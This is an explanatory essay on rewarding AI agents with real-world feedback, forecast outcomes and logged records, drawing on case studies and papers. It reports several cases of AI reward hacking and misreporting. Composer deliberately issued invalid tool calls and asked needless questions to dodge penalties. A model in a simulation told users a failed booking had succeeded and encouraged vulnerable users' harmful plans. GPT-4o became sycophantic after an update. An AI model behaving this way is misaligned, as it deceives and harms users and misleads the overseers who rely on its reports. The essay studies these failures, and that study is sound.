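Cursor ran an A/B test, giving some users a new version of Composer 1.5 and others the old one. With the new version, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and the delay before responses fell by 10.3%. These gains are modest and were reported without error margins. They may also overstate the improvement, because the measures are similar to the user reactions that supply the reward.

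Composer also learned two ways to exploit its reward. One involved tool calls, the fixed-format commands an agent issues to read a file or run a program. Cursor originally discarded any example that contained an invalid call, so Composer learned to issue invalid calls on purpose when it was likely to fail. If a success earns 1 and a failure earns −1, an agent with a 20% chance of success earns −0.6 on average by attempting the task, while a discarded example counts as 0. Cursor fixed this by treating examples with invalid calls as failures.

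Composer's other trick was to ask needless questions. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. It therefore learned to put off risky edits by asking the user to clarify the request. Some of these questions are useful, but the reward didn't discourage asking too many, and the share of responses with edits fell steeply. Cursor's staff noticed the fall while monitoring and changed the reward.

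In both cases, Composer had found an action that avoided a penalty. The Tab model can also avoid a penalty by showing nothing, which always earns zero. This is harmless for Tab because a programmer can keep typing without a suggestion, whereas a Composer user has asked for work and is waiting for it.

### Who gives hearts, and when

A programmer who uses Composer reacts to an edit just by continuing to work, whereas most people in a chat don't react at all. Users of Meta's AI assistant can press and hold a message to give it a heart, but *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that only about 0.1% of messages receive one.

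Hearts are too rare for GRPO to use directly, and a user normally sees only one answer to each prompt. Even if Meta could show sixteen answers to the same prompt to sixteen identical users, one each, more than 98% of such groups would contain no heart and so provide no training signal.

Han and colleagues instead trained a reward model to predict the chance that a message will receive a heart. They used a million examples, sampled so that 10% had received a heart. Reward models lose surprisingly little accuracy when they learn from single answers instead of pairs. In a side experiment with a public set of human comparisons, discarding one answer from every pair lowered accuracy by only about 3%.

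The larger problem is that users who leave hearts aren't a random sample of satisfied users. Hearts are most common in friendly chats, recommendations and personal writing, and people often use them to end a conversation warmly. Refusals rarely get one, even when refusing was right. Someone who asks about a tax rule may be happy with the answer and leave without reacting, and that answer then gets the same label in the training data as a useless one.

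Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because they correlate with users staying active. New users whose rate of giving hearts was ten percentage points higher on their first day had 8% higher odds of still being active in their second week. For thumbs-ups, the figure was 5%. The analysis adjusted for several differences between users, such as how many prompts they sent on the first day, but enthusiastic people may still both give more hearts and come back more. If so, users won't necessarily stay longer when a model gets more hearts from them.

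### Training a model to earn hearts

The reward model was very good at predicting how a new version of the assistant would do. Across ten versions, its average score on a fixed set of prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts from real users. It was less accurate for single messages, scoring a message with a heart higher than one without 85% of the time. It was poor at telling true answers from false ones.

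Han and colleagues then trained three otherwise identical models, giving the predicted hearts a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3 alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. Each model answered about a million prompts from real users.

| Weight on hearts | Hearts per 100,000 messages (approximate) | Helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1.53 | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | 110 | 1.46 | 2.0% |
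| 0.3 | 128 | 1.28 | 2.8% |

The strongest setting raised hearts by 28%, or 28 more per 100,000 messages. The weaker setting added about 9.7 per 100,000, a gain that barely reached statistical significance and that a company with a small audience couldn't have detected.

The models trained to earn heart reactions from users became more cheerful, asked about half as many follow-up questions, and said goodbye more often. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive a heart, because people give hearts as they leave. The strongest version sometimes replied to gibberish by saying goodbye, and did so again when sent more gibberish.

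The extra goodbyes probably explain little of the gain. If goodbyes kept their twofold advantage, the extra ones would add only about 2 of the 28 points. The change in tone is a more likely cause, since hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and companionship.

Han and colleagues say that the training maintained helpfulness and safety. That is hard to reconcile with a 16% fall in the helpfulness score at the strongest setting, and they prefer the weaker setting, where the score fell about 4%. The problem is that a heart mostly measures warmth. The reward model wasn't much at fault, since it predicted more hearts and real users gave more.

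### Why another Meta team avoided direct optimisation

In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) describe fifteen versions of the model behind the AI characters that people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They trained models to predict five user reactions: continuing the conversation within ten minutes, giving a heart, a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down, and writing feedback. They decided none of these predictions was safe to use directly as a reward.

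- People often ignore a clarifying question and give the thumbs-up to the final answer, so the prediction favours long answers over questions.
- Thumbs-ups tend to come at the end of a conversation, where thanks and flattery are common.
- The ratio of positive to negative reactions differs between uses, such as romantic role-play and making images, so the predictor can score the topic instead of the answer.
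- The predictor gives too much weight to the user's mood earlier in the conversation.

The bias against questions is the reverse of what happened at Cursor, where the reward encouraged too many questions. Whether a policy asks too many questions or too few depends on how the developers score a turn in which it doesn't deliver the work.

The biases about topic and mood should do less direct harm under GRPO. All the answers in a group follow the same conversation, so a bonus for a popular topic goes to every answer and cancels out. But a predictor that gets most of its accuracy from the topic has learned little about which answer is better, and the remaining differences in reward may be mostly noise.

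Trained annotators provided the main reward in Nie and colleagues' work by judging which of two answers was more engaging. The researchers used predictions of whether users would continue the conversation or give a thumbs-up only as extra scores for selecting good answers, which the next version of the model then learned to imitate. This limits the damage from flaws in the predictor, because the policy can't keep searching for new answers that exploit them.

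Using annotators didn't remove the risk of over-optimisation. Meta's reward models scored version 12 above its predecessor on 70.7% of prompts from real users, well above the usual range, but on only 43.7% of prompts from internal testing. In the A/B test, use per active user fell by 2.9%. The team now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning.

Seven of the eight versions released to the public increased use. Fresh data helped here too, as training on prompts from the latest model's conversations instead of older ones raised use per active user by 10.6%. The team aimed to increase use from the start, but more use isn't the same as benefit, since a lonely user who stays up half the night talking with a character counts as a success.

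### Watching time against a reward model

A video app can collect a reaction to everything it shows, because watching is a reaction. The OneRec Team's *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a system that recommends short videos on Kuaishou, a Chinese platform with 400 million daily users. The first version of OneRec learned from a reward model that combined several goals. For the second, the team also tried a reward taken directly from users' behaviour.

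Raw watch time would favour long videos, so the system compares each viewing with the same person's past viewings of videos of similar length. If someone watches 40 seconds of a one-minute video, and 80% of their past viewings of similar videos lasted 40 seconds or less, the score is 0.8. Viewings in the top quarter of scores get an advantage of +1, videos that the user marks as disliked get −1, and the rest get 0.

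The team tested both rewards with the new system. The table shows changes relative to the first OneRec on Kuaishou's main app.

| Measure | Reward model | Direct user signals |
|---|---|---|
| Time in the app | +0.27% | +0.30% |
| Time watching | +0.54% | +0.61% |
| Videos viewed | +0.51% | +0.65% |
| Likes | +6.6% | +2.4% |
| Comments | +15.5% | +0.9% |
| Forwards | +12.0% | +0.8% |

Direct signals did slightly better on the three measures of viewing and much worse on likes, comments and forwards. On Kuaishou Lite, a second version of the app, they did better only on time spent in the app. The OneRec Team attributes these results to each reward improving what it measured. The experiment therefore compares two definitions of success as much as two sources of reward.

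The source of the recommendations in the training data mattered more. In a smaller test, training on reactions to the older pipeline's recommendations reduced comments on the main app by 5.0%. When the data also included reactions to OneRec's recommendations, comments rose by 6.4%.

Agents can hack direct feedback even when there is no reward model to exploit, contrary to what the OneRec Team argues. Composer's policy did so with broken tool calls, which exploited the rules that turned behaviour into a score. Direct feedback also can't reward a video that nobody has seen. When OneRec-V2 handled every request from a test group, views of newly uploaded videos fell by 45% on the main app and 37% on Kuaishou Lite, compared with the first OneRec. The system's architecture had also changed, so the reward may not be the whole cause.

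### How approval and benefit come apart

Users can approve of things that harm them. They may prefer agreement to correction, react long before the harm appears, or not see what an agent did on their behalf. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) lists these reasons and adds that some people may reward bad behaviour deliberately.

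They tested the effects of training on such feedback by having language models play the users. The policy was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training and initially behaved well in nearly all the situations. After each round of conversations, training made answers that got a thumbs-up more likely and those that got a thumbs-down less likely.

In one situation, the user wanted to book a trip, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. The model tended to get bad feedback when it reported the error honestly, so it learned to say that the booking had succeeded or to talk the user out of travelling. In another situation, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to take drugs or commit violence, and approved when it encouraged them. Within a few rounds, the model learned to encourage them.

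Few real users would approve of that, so Williams and colleagues also tested a population in which only a small share of therapy users were easy to manipulate. These users' descriptions included hints that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Even when they made up 2% of the population, the model learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful plans, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

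An A/B test could easily miss this. Suppose manipulation raises approval from 40% to 90% among the vulnerable 2% of users and doesn't change approval among the rest. Average approval then rises by one percentage point, so the harm looks like a small improvement.

Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed little change in the manipulative models. Adding safety examples during training improved the safety scores but hardly reduced the harmful behaviour. Having a model judge remove bad conversations from the training data worked somewhat better, though it sometimes led to subtler manipulation. The simulated users approved of harmful answers because of how the researchers set them up, so the study doesn't show how common such users are. It does show that safety training and standard tests are weak protection if such users exist.

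A milder case affected real users five months later, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on April 24 and 25, 2025. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explains that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and to how recent the data was. Each change had looked good alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. The ratings were therefore probably one of several causes.

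OpenAI's standard tests looked good before the release, and the small group of users in its A/B test liked the new model. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for flattery, and it gave the users' approval more weight than the testers' unease. The problem was clear two days after the rollout finished, and OpenAI began restoring the previous version on April 28. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This is a problem for Silver and Sutton's plan to make the user's satisfaction the overriding goal, unless the agent waits long enough before asking how satisfied the user is.

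### Competing for an audience

The pressure to please may be stronger when agents compete for customers or votes. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, one Qwen and one Llama, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, the model wrote two messages, twenty simulated people chose between them, and the model learned to imitate the winning message. In a variant, it also learned to predict the audience's comments.

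The headline finding for sales, a 6.3% increase alongside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, combines results from two training methods. The 6.3% increase means that simulated customers chose the trained Llama model's pitch over the original model's about 56.3% of the time instead of 50%. The method that produced this 6.3-point gain raised deception by only 5.7%. The 14.0% rise comes from the variant with comments, where the sales gain was 5.9 points.

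The rates were also low. In the variant with comments, the share of misleading pitches rose from 2.28% to 2.60%, or about three more per thousand. GPT-4o checked the pitches three times, and in two of those checks it flagged 2.54% both before and after training. This increase could easily be noise.

Some of the other results are stronger. False claims in Qwen's social media posts rose from 1.7% to 4.8%, but fell in Llama's. Rates of harmful content rose in 18 of the 20 combinations of model, method and kind of content. With a second simulated audience, whose members had only demographic profiles, they rose in 13 of 20. Populist rhetoric and misleading sales claims rose on average with both audiences, so the effect is probably real, but its size depends heavily on the audience.

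El and Zou also asked real people to choose between pitches from the original and trained Llama models. Participants preferred the trained model's pitches in 56.2% of 925 comparisons, close to the simulated result. But they judged the products only by their descriptions. In one example, a trained model wrote that a watch case was made of silicone, which the product information didn't mention. People can penalize that kind of invention only once they've received the product and found, say, that the case is plastic.

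### When real users catch what a benchmark misses

Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that training on live use gives a model more to exploit, but they argue that it also makes cheating harder to get away with. A model that cheats on a benchmark gets a higher score, whereas real users "trying to get things done are less forgiving", so each attempted hack shows developers a problem, as a bug report would.

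This is a good argument when the user can see the failure soon. If Composer breaks a program, the programmer has to repair it, and will probably delete the edit or complain within the hour. A benchmark with weak tests might have passed the same edit. The argument is weaker for a false booking confirmation, because the traveller may give a thumbs-up today and only learn at the airport that the confirmation was false.

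To be noticed, the failure must also show up somewhere other than the reward. Cursor noticed the needless questions because its staff were watching the editing rate. OpenAI's users helped expose the flattery after the full release, but the A/B test had also used real people, and their approval had counted in favour of the update. Harm to a small group is even harder to notice unless developers look at that group separately or read its conversations.

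Longer tasks could improve user feedback. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work for hours before returning to the user, who will then judge a finished result instead of a single edit. Users would give feedback less often, but it would be better informed. Signals that arrive weeks later are much harder to use. Han and colleagues warn that it is difficult to predict from a single answer whether a user will return, because so much else affects that decision.

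## Can forecasts be rewarded once events have happened?

Later results are much easier to use as rewards for forecasts than for answers in a chat. If an agent gives a bill a 70% chance of passing by Friday, the forecast can be scored against the vote without a judge assessing the agent's reasoning. The forecast also rarely affects the vote. *Future-as-Label* (2026) treats such questions as an extension of verifiable rewards, with the check coming after a delay. Forecasting is therefore the cleanest case of using a real-world outcome as a reward, although each outcome still depends a lot on luck.

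### Scoring a probability

The usual measure is the Brier score, which counts the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

loss = (forecast − outcome)²

The reward is the negative of this loss. Suppose the true chance of an event is 0.7, and compare an honest forecast with an overconfident one.

| Forecast | Loss if the event happens (70%) | Loss if it doesn't (30%) | Expected loss |
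|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |

The honest forecast, 0.7, has the lowest expected loss, and any other forecast raises that loss by the square of its distance from 0.7. A score is called proper when the honest forecast has the lowest expected loss.

On a single question, however, the overconfident forecast does better 70% of the time. The difference between the two losses averages 0.04 but has a standard deviation of 0.183, so the average difference reaches two standard errors only after about 84 independent questions:

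(2 × 0.183 / 0.04)² ≈ 84

Standard GRPO makes this worse. If a group contains just these two forecasts, dividing by the standard deviation gives the forecast of 0.9 an advantage of +1 if the event happens and −1 if it doesn't, which averages +0.4. Training therefore pushes the policy towards 0.9 and, by the same arithmetic, from 0.9 towards certainty. Without the division, the advantages are +0.04 and −0.16, which average −0.02, so training favours the honest forecast. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves that the division can also distort forecasts with more than two possible outcomes. In the paper's experiments, the division made the probabilities worse but hardly changed how often the outcome the model rated most likely was correct.

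### Practising on the past

Past events are the quickest source of forecasting questions with known answers. A language model's training data ends at some date, so it doesn't include the outcomes of later events. Developers can ask the model about a later event, show it only news from before the event, and score the forecast immediately.

In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model this way. They used 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on events, and about 100,000 software-generated questions. With standard GRPO and no other safeguards, 39.3% of the model's forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, compared with 7.9% without the division. The best version used another algorithm that also avoids the division. The table shows Brier scores on 1,265 later questions, where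 answering 50% every time would score 0.25.

| Forecaster | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| The model before training | 0.215 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 |
| The trained model, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 |
| Polymarket prices | 0.151 |

Combining seven forecasts may explain part of the small lead over o1. The betting crowd was far ahead of both.

Even so, the trained model made money in a simulation. On each question it paid the market price plus one cent for costs to buy one share, which was worth $1 if the bet won. It bet yes if its forecast was above the market price and no if it was below. The model made $52 on stakes of $433, compared with $39 for o1. A forecaster can be less accurate than the market and still profit, because the bet depends only on whether the forecast is above or below the price. If the market price implies a 50% chance and the true chance is 60%, a forecast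 of 90% is less accurate than the price but still leads to the right bet. Nearly all the profit came from questions that the market priced between 40% and 60%.

### Questions without a list of answers

Random guesses on an evenly balanced yes-or-no question are right half the time, so training on such questions often reinforces bad reasoning. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) instead used open-ended questions, such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister. One language model drafted 745,000 questions from 248,000 news articles, and another filtered them down to about 52,000. The model being trained had to name an answer and give the probability that it was right. A small model then checked whether the answer matched the one in the article. This reintroduces a judge, but its task is easy, such as recognising two forms of the same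 person's name.

In an adapted version of the Brier score, a right answer with stated probability q earns 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one earns −q². An honest guess with a 10% chance of being right earns only 0.01 on average, hardly more than not trying. A model trained on this reward alone answered "Unknown", with almost no confidence, about 40% of the time. Chandak and colleagues added a full point for a right answer, which raised the average reward for that guess to 0.11 and cut the "Unknown" answers to about 4%. Because the extra point doesn't depend on the stated probability, the model still earns the highest average reward by stating its true confidence.

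The resulting eight-billion-parameter model had a better Brier score than OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B on 302 later questions. Training on open-ended questions alone did not improve forecasts on yes-or-no questions, so the final training included both kinds.

### How old questions leak their answers

A replayed question is useful only if the model has no access to the outcome. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu et al., 2026) notes that the answer may already be in the model's original training data. Search engines can also reveal it, because publishers update old articles and later events affect which results rank highest.

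Forecasting questions sometimes contain their own answers. Chandak and colleagues found such leaks in over 40% of the questions they had selected, before they cleaned up the wording. Training on 30,000 uncleaned drafts made a model worse at forecasting, probably because it learned to look for the leaked answer. Training helped once the leaks were removed, and 10,000 fully filtered questions worked better than 30,000 that had only had their leaks removed.

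The choice of questions can also leak information. If a developer in June collects questions of the form "Will this happen by December?" that have already been settled, most of the answers will be yes, because a no usually isn't final until December. Turtel and colleagues therefore tested only on questions whose original closing date had passed. They also showed the model each training question only once, because on a second pass it had begun to learn the outcomes themselves.

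### Storing a forecast until the answer arrives

The surest way to prevent leaks is to ask before anyone knows the answer. In *FutureWorld*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a system that does this every day. It collects events from 72 websites and turns them into yes-or-no questions, such as whether the next day's highest temperature in Dallas will be 84–85°F. About 2,000 questions a day pass the quality filters, and the system keeps 500, chosen to balance topics and avoid near-duplicates.

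At 8 p.m. the agent makes four attempts at each question, with at least one web search per attempt. The system stores everything the agent did, but there is no reward yet. At 8:30 p.m. the next day, the system looks up the outcomes, fills in the Brier rewards and updates the policy with GRPO. The policy has changed by at most one day's training since it made the forecasts, so the data is still nearly on-policy.

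Even at this short range, about 36% of the questions had no available answer the next evening, and the system discarded them. At that rate, 500 questions give about 1,300 scored attempts a day, or about 10,000 over the eight-day experiment.

Han, Zhang and colleagues trained three models with three to eight billion parameters, saved a copy of each model daily, and tested all the copies on the same 500 new questions. Accuracy, Brier score and calibration (how closely stated probabilities match the frequency of events) improved over the eight days in all three models, though not at every step. The models also improved on a separate daily test that included multiple-choice and numerical questions. One weakness is that the agents could look up betting odds and earn a good reward by copying them, which teaches an agent to look up forecasts more than to make its own.

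### Several forecasts of one event

Ye and colleagues also used past events, but their agent had to gather its own evidence by searching a dated news archive. It forecast each event on several dates, so 1,028 events provided 3,965 training tasks. The eventual outcome determined the reward for each forecast.

Training on several dates per event improved GLM-4.5-Air's Brier score from 0.731 to 0.626, while training on only one date per event reached 0.668. These scores add up the squared errors over all the possible answers, so they run higher than Turtel and colleagues' scores. Dividing the probability evenly among the answers gives 0.771. The extra dates helped most with early forecasts, lowering the score by 0.072 for forecasts made more than two weeks before the event was settled and by 0.017 for those made in the last three days.

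The researchers also gave the articles found by the trained and untrained agents to the same set of models. The trained agent's articles improved those models' scores by 0.011 to 0.016. When both agents read the same articles, the trained one scored better by about 0.06, so training had mostly improved how it turned evidence into probabilities. After training, the model still typically gave the actual outcome only about two thirds of the probability that the crowd did, up from about half.

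In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) also trained an agent to search for itself. It scored 0.254, compared with 0.256 for Claude Opus 4.5, at about 5% of the cost. A difference of 0.002 on 265 questions is well within chance, so the lower cost is the more convincing result.

### How AI forecasters compare with people

By late 2026 the best AI forecasters were roughly level with the best people. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a contest between ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots on Metaculus, a forecasting site. The professionals won by 0.26 points per question, a margin indistinguishable from a tie. In the second quarter of 2025 their margin had been 20 points. People still took the top four individual places. *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that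 an AI won a season of the Metaculus Cup, a separate tournament, for the first time.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* makes a similar claim about superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the institute collected the human forecasts in 2024, while the AI systems have kept improving since. The institute acknowledges this and planned a new human round for autumn 2026. The Metaculus contest is better evidence because the people and AI systems competed at the same time.

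These results don't show how much outcome rewards contributed. The top system on ForecastBench in July 2026 searches for news and combines forecasts from several models, and its published description doesn't mention training on outcomes. Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events* measures the effect of outcome rewards more directly. Training on outcomes raised GPT-OSS-120B's score on Metaculus questions from 38.6 to 45.8, level with the best general models. Giving every question the same base rate would score 22.3.

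### The questions that never get asked

Developers choose questions that settle soon and have an undisputed answer. FutureWorld's questions settle within a day, and most of Chandak and colleagues' answers are names or places of one to three words. Questions from betting sites also lean towards American politics, sport and cryptocurrency prices. An agent can become very good at such questions without learning to predict whether a research programme will succeed.

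A large number of questions can also contain little information if their answers depend on the same event. If the highest temperature in Dallas is 84°F, the answer to every question about a range that excludes 84°F is no. Suppose questions come in groups of four, and the differences in loss within a group have a correlation of 0.5. Telling the honest forecast from the overconfident one then takes 210 questions instead of 84. Ye and colleagues allowed for this in their error margins by resampling whole events rather than single forecasts.

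Delay is the hardest limit to overcome. A ten-year forecast can't be rewarded until the ten years have passed. Practising on past questions doesn't help, because the model's training data would have to end before the ten years began. A model whose data ends in 2025 can't practise on ten-year questions until 2035.

Developers can reward a forecast earlier by scoring it against a later market price. If the price is 0.7, a forecast of 0.9 loses 0.04 under squared error, however the event turns out. But the agent also learns the crowd's mistakes. Xu and colleagues describe the choice between outcomes and market prices as a tradeoff between variance and bias. Using market prices also means relying partly on human opinion again, and it works only where the crowd forecasts well. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, points out that top forecasters, human and AI, have underestimated AI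 progress every year.

### Predicting an event and causing one

Because a forecast doesn't affect the event, its reward never tests the effect of an action. Suppose 60% of companies that hire restructuring advisers fail within a year, compared with 10% of other companies. A forecaster earns a good reward by learning these two rates. An agent that used them to give advice would tell a struggling company not to hire advisers, even if advisers save some of their clients. The comparison is confounded because companies hire advisers when they are already in trouble, and that trouble also causes the failures. Rewarding more forecasts of the same kind would only make the agent surer of the two rates.

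Alexander's example asks whether the economy will be bad in 2027 if the Democrats win the 2026 election. A bad economy could help them win and then continue, so the right answer might be "probably" even if their victory does no harm. An AI could make separate forecasts for many combinations of circumstances, such as a strong or weak economy before the vote, and compare cases that differ only in who wins. This removes the confounding only if those circumstances include every important factor that affects both the election result and the later economy.

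The Forecasting Research Institute is testing how well AI forecasters can judge causes using Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one decision and play on. Real events such as elections can't be replayed, so outside games a reward for good decisions has to come from experiments or from careful use of records.

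## What can be learned from records of past decisions and their results?

Hospitals, firms and schools have recorded millions of decisions and their results. A hospital's database lists the drugs each patient got and who survived, a shop's sales records include the discounts it offered, and a journal's files show which papers it accepted and rejected. Such logged data seems like a good source of reward because the results are real and already known, and an agent can learn from them without putting anyone at risk.

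However, each record contains the result of only one action. If a policy proposes sixteen treatment plans for a patient, the database has a result only for the one the doctor chose. The doctor's reasons for choosing that plan often affect the result too. This is the same confounding that made restructuring advisers look harmful.

### A better treatment that looks worse

Suppose a hospital has records of 200 patients. Its doctors think treatment A is stronger, so they mostly reserve it for severe cases.

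| | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Severe cases | 40 of 80 recovered (50%) | 8 of 20 recovered (40%) |
| Mild cases | 18 of 20 recovered (90%) | 64 of 80 recovered (80%) |
| All cases | 58 of 100 recovered (58%) | 72 of 100 recovered (72%) |

A's recovery rate is ten percentage points higher than B's in both groups. B leads in the bottom row only because most of its patients were mild cases, who usually recover on either treatment. An agent that took its reward from the bottom row would learn to prescribe B to everyone. About 120 of the 200 patients would then recover, compared with 140 if they all got A.

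Inverse-propensity weighting can correct this. The propensity is the chance that a patient of a given kind got the treatment in question. Mild patients had only a 20% chance of getting A, so the 20 who did get it have to stand in for all 100, and each counts five times (1/0.2). Each severe patient who got A counts 1.25 times (1/0.8). In general:

recovery rate under A = (1 / number of patients) × sum, over patients who got A, of (result / chance of getting A)

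The result is 1 for a recovery and 0 otherwise. The two treatments then come out in the right order:

- A: (40/0.8 + 18/0.2) / 200 = 70%
- B: (8/0.2 + 64/0.8) / 200 = 60%

The same method can score a policy that treats patients differently, by counting only the records in which the doctor did what the policy would have done. Giving A to severe cases and B to mild ones scores (40/0.8 + 64/0.8) / 200 = 65%. Training can use these scores to choose between policies without treating any new patients.

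### Patients nobody treated that way

Weighting works only if every kind of patient had some chance of getting each treatment the policy might choose, a condition called overlap. If the doctors had given A to all 100 severe patients, the records would contain nothing about B in severe cases, and no formula could estimate its effect there from those records alone. Having just one severe patient on B would be nearly as bad. That patient would have a weight of 100, and the estimate for B would be 50 percentage points higher if the patient recovered than if not.

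A learning algorithm can favor actions that rarely appear in the records. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, trained policies on intensive-care records of patients with sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. The policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Doctors had treated nearly all such patients aggressively, and many had died. With almost no examples of very sick patients left untreated, the algorithm estimated that minimal treatment might work better.

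They advise considering only actions that doctors took often enough for the records to show the results. This is sensible, but it makes logged data a poor source of the unfamiliar strategies that Silver and Sutton hope for. The records contain no results for treatments that nobody tried, so an agent can't be rewarded for them and can learn only which of the doctors' existing habits worked best.

### Two chances to be right

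A model fit to the records can also predict each patient's result under each treatment. The doubly robust estimator combines these predictions with weighting. It takes the average prediction for a treatment and adds the weighted average of the prediction errors among patients who received that treatment.

Suppose the prediction model ignores severity and predicts a 58% chance of recovery under A for every patient. Among the patients who got A, that is 8 points too high for severe cases and 32 points too low for mild ones. Weighting these errors by the correct propensities gives a correction of +12 points, which brings the estimate to 58 + 12 = 70%, the right answer. Now suppose the model is right and the propensities are wrong. The errors then average zero in each group, so the correction also averages zero despite the wrong weights, and the estimate is again 70%.

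With enough data, the estimator is therefore accurate if either of its two parts is correct. If both leave out severity, the correction is zero and the estimate is 58%, the misleading figure from the bottom row of the table.

### When the reason for a choice isn't in the records

If the hospital never recorded severity, every patient seems to have had a 50% chance of getting A. Every weight is then 2, so weighting leaves the figures at 58% for A and 72% for B. These figures are wrong, but nothing in the output shows it. Gottesman and colleagues note that no statistical test can confirm that the records include every confounder, so somebody who knows the disease has to judge whether anything important is missing.

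More data doesn't solve this either. In 2026, researchers at the University of Oxford used the records of over 1.6 million people in the UK with heart failure to estimate the effects of beta-blockers and digoxin. Randomised trials had already shown that beta-blockers improve survival and that digoxin has a neutral effect. The researchers tried four methods, from traditional statistics to deep learning, and none reproduced the trial results.

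Analysts can at least calculate how wrong a hidden reason could make them. In the example without severity, each patient's odds of getting A look like 1 to 1. Suppose something the doctor saw but didn't write down could have made the real odds up to Λ times higher or lower. If Λ is 4, a patient's real chance of getting A was between 20% and 80%, so the correct weight is between 5 and 1.25. To find the lowest possible recovery rate for A, analysts give the patients who recovered the smallest weights allowed while keeping the total at 200. To find the highest, they give those patients the largest weights allowed, with the same total.

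| Λ | Recovery under A | Recovery under B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no hidden reasons) | 58% | 72% |
| 2 | 43.5–68.5% | 58.0–79.0% |
| 4 | 36.3–73.8% | 45.0–82.5% |
| No limit | 29.0–79.0% | 36.0–86.0% |

The true rates are 70% and 60%. Severity changed the odds by a factor of 4, and with the setting at 4, each range contains the true rate. But the ranges overlap too much to tell from the records which treatment is better. A cautious developer could use the lower end of each range as the reward, so that a policy gets credit only for results that hidden reasons couldn't explain.

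*Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Evaluation in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) extends this approach to sequences of decisions, where Λ limits how much hidden factors could change the probabilities of what happens next. In a sepsis simulator, one estimate of a new policy's worst-case value fell from 0.532 to 0.338 as Λ rose from 1 to 4. The estimates were noisy, and a second method's estimate rose from 0.386 to 0.534 as Λ rose from 1 to 2, although the true worst-case value can't rise with Λ. People also can't determine the right Λ from the records, so they still have to judge how large the safety margin should be.

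### One record in a million

Treating a patient over several days takes many decisions, and the weights multiply:

weight = (policy's chance of action 1 / doctors' chance of action 1) × (the same ratio for action 2) × …

Suppose the new policy always picks one action at each step, and the doctors picked that action half the time. A record's weight doubles each time the doctor's action matches the policy's and drops to zero at the first mismatch. After 20 steps, only about one record in a million (0.5²⁰) still has any weight, and its weight is about a million. The estimate then depends almost entirely on whether that one patient lived.

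In the sepsis records that Gottesman and colleagues studied, doctors made a decision every four hours. Of the 3,855 patients in the test data, on average only 25 had received exactly what the learned policy recommended at every step. Those 25 were not typical, as they had stayed for an average of 3.7 steps, compared with 13 for patients in general. Even a policy that always copied the doctors' most common choice matched the full treatment of only 167 patients.

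The simplest estimators gave values many orders of magnitude outside the possible range of −100 to 100. Dividing by the total weight instead of the number of patients makes estimates steadier but adds some bias. By one such estimate, the best policy was never to give treatment. The records that match this policy belong to patients who were never ill enough to need the drugs, and most of them survived.

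*Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021), another study of sepsis treatment, left out this kind of evaluation because of the same problem. Doctors rarely withhold treatment from critical patients, so if an agent does, the records of critical patients who died get almost no weight and those deaths barely affect the agent's score.

Gottesman and colleagues suggest letting the policy spread its probability over several reasonable actions, so that more records can be used to evaluate it. Frequent results also help. In diabetes care, for example, a glucose reading can serve as the reward for each step, so an analyst doesn't need a record that matches the policy from beginning to end.

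### Early substitutes for late results

A system can store a decision and assign its reward once the result is known, as FutureWorld does with forecasts, but this is of little use when the result takes years or rarely occurs. Designers usually then reward something that arrives sooner or more often. For example, a school that wants its students to finish a degree might reward a tutoring agent based on the students' end-of-term scores.

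Suppose, in past records, students who scored ten points higher on a test were five percentage points more likely to graduate. The school can treat a ten-point gain from tutoring as a five-percentage-point increase in the chance of graduating only if tutoring affects graduation entirely through what the test measures. The link between scores and graduation also has to be causal, and it has to stay the same when an agent starts trying to raise the scores.

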